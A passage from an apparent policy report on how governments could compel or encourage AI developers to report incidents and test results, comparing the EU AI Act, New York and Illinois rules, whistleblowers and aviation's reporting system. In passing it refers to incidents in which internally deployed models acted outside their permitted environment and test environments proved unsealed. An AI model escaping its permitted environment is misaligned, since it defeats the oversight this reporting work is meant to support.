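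The 2002 law is more promising. It exempts volunteered information from freedom-of-information requests and restricts its use in civil suits, much as Congress did for surveys about the year 2000 computer problem. The protected information includes an operator's ability to resist an attack and its past problems with repair and recovery. Without new legislation, CISA could probably use the law to ask hospitals about patching times and backup tests, then publish totals that identify nobody. CISA would still need staff to run the survey and a way to persuade hospitals to answer.

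### Powers to compel

Several governments already have, or will soon have, powers to demand evidence from developers.

| Remedy | What an estimator could gain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, test models and fine companies | Other governments have no right to the answers |
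| New York's law, from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Reports go to state officials, and the definition of an incident limits what they see |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | A check on what developers claim | Too late for the models of 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Sight of tests and incidents that the company did not report | Without a law, the company can end the arrangement |
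| Whistleblower channels | News of a test that the company never declared | Depends on one employee knowing and being willing to speak |

The European powers are the strongest. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to answer or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. New York's fines are much smaller, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine would be small for OpenAI, which said the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing possible incidents, according to Information Age.

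The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity also gives national authorities powers over operators. They can inspect important hospitals, banks and utilities, order security audits and demand evidence of their defences. In principle, then, European officials can demand the information needed for both halves of a joint estimate. But the powers over developers belong to the Commission, so somebody would still have to combine its information with that of the national authorities.

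It isn't clear that any of these laws would have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner, since each requires reports to authorities in its own jurisdiction. Australia is considering a compulsory reporting scheme for AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Australia also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. A similar duty to notify Australia would have brought the Medicare report forward by about four weeks, though it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. But the proposal covers only publicly released models. OpenAI's agent was internal and Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, so it would cover neither.

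Ortega's definition of an incident is more useful. Before release, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The agencies producing a joint estimate could adapt this definition by listing their own assumptions, such as "the developer's test environments are sealed", and requiring a report whenever one turns out to be false. Anthropic's discovery of 23 July would have immediately qualified as an incident, even if nobody had been harmed.

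### Would compelled answers be worse?

The main objection to forcing companies to answer questions is that a company facing fines will leave the answers to its lawyers, who will address only the exact question asked. Voluntary cooperation has produced evidence that a legislator might not have thought to demand. For example, METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under an agreement with OpenAI, and government testers worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards. A developer might withdraw such help if everything it shared could be used to punish it.

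Voluntary answers can also be minimal. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, sent Anthropic questions about its three incidents, and the company replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that it had not fully answered most of the questions or released the logs he wanted. The gaps he listed included how often internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar is a critic of the company, and Anthropic had said in July that it was withholding most transcripts to protect the organisations affected. It was also arranging an independent review by METR. Still, Casar could not compel fuller answers by letter alone.

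Aviation shows how a government can combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. American operators must report accidents, while pilots can report lesser mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. A similar rule for AI could require developers to report serious incidents and protect those that promptly volunteer near misses.

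For capability evidence, developers should be required to report facts that leave little room for interpretation, such as which tests they ran, on which versions, on what dates, and when they discovered each incident. Lawyers can argue about whether a safeguard is "adequate", but a list of tests is either complete or incomplete, and a whistleblower can expose an omission. Explanations, raw reasoning and early access can stay voluntary. If a developer declares twelve tests and shares nine results, the estimator can ask about the other three. The estimator should assume those results are bad unless an independent body such as UK AISI confirms a security reason for withholding them.
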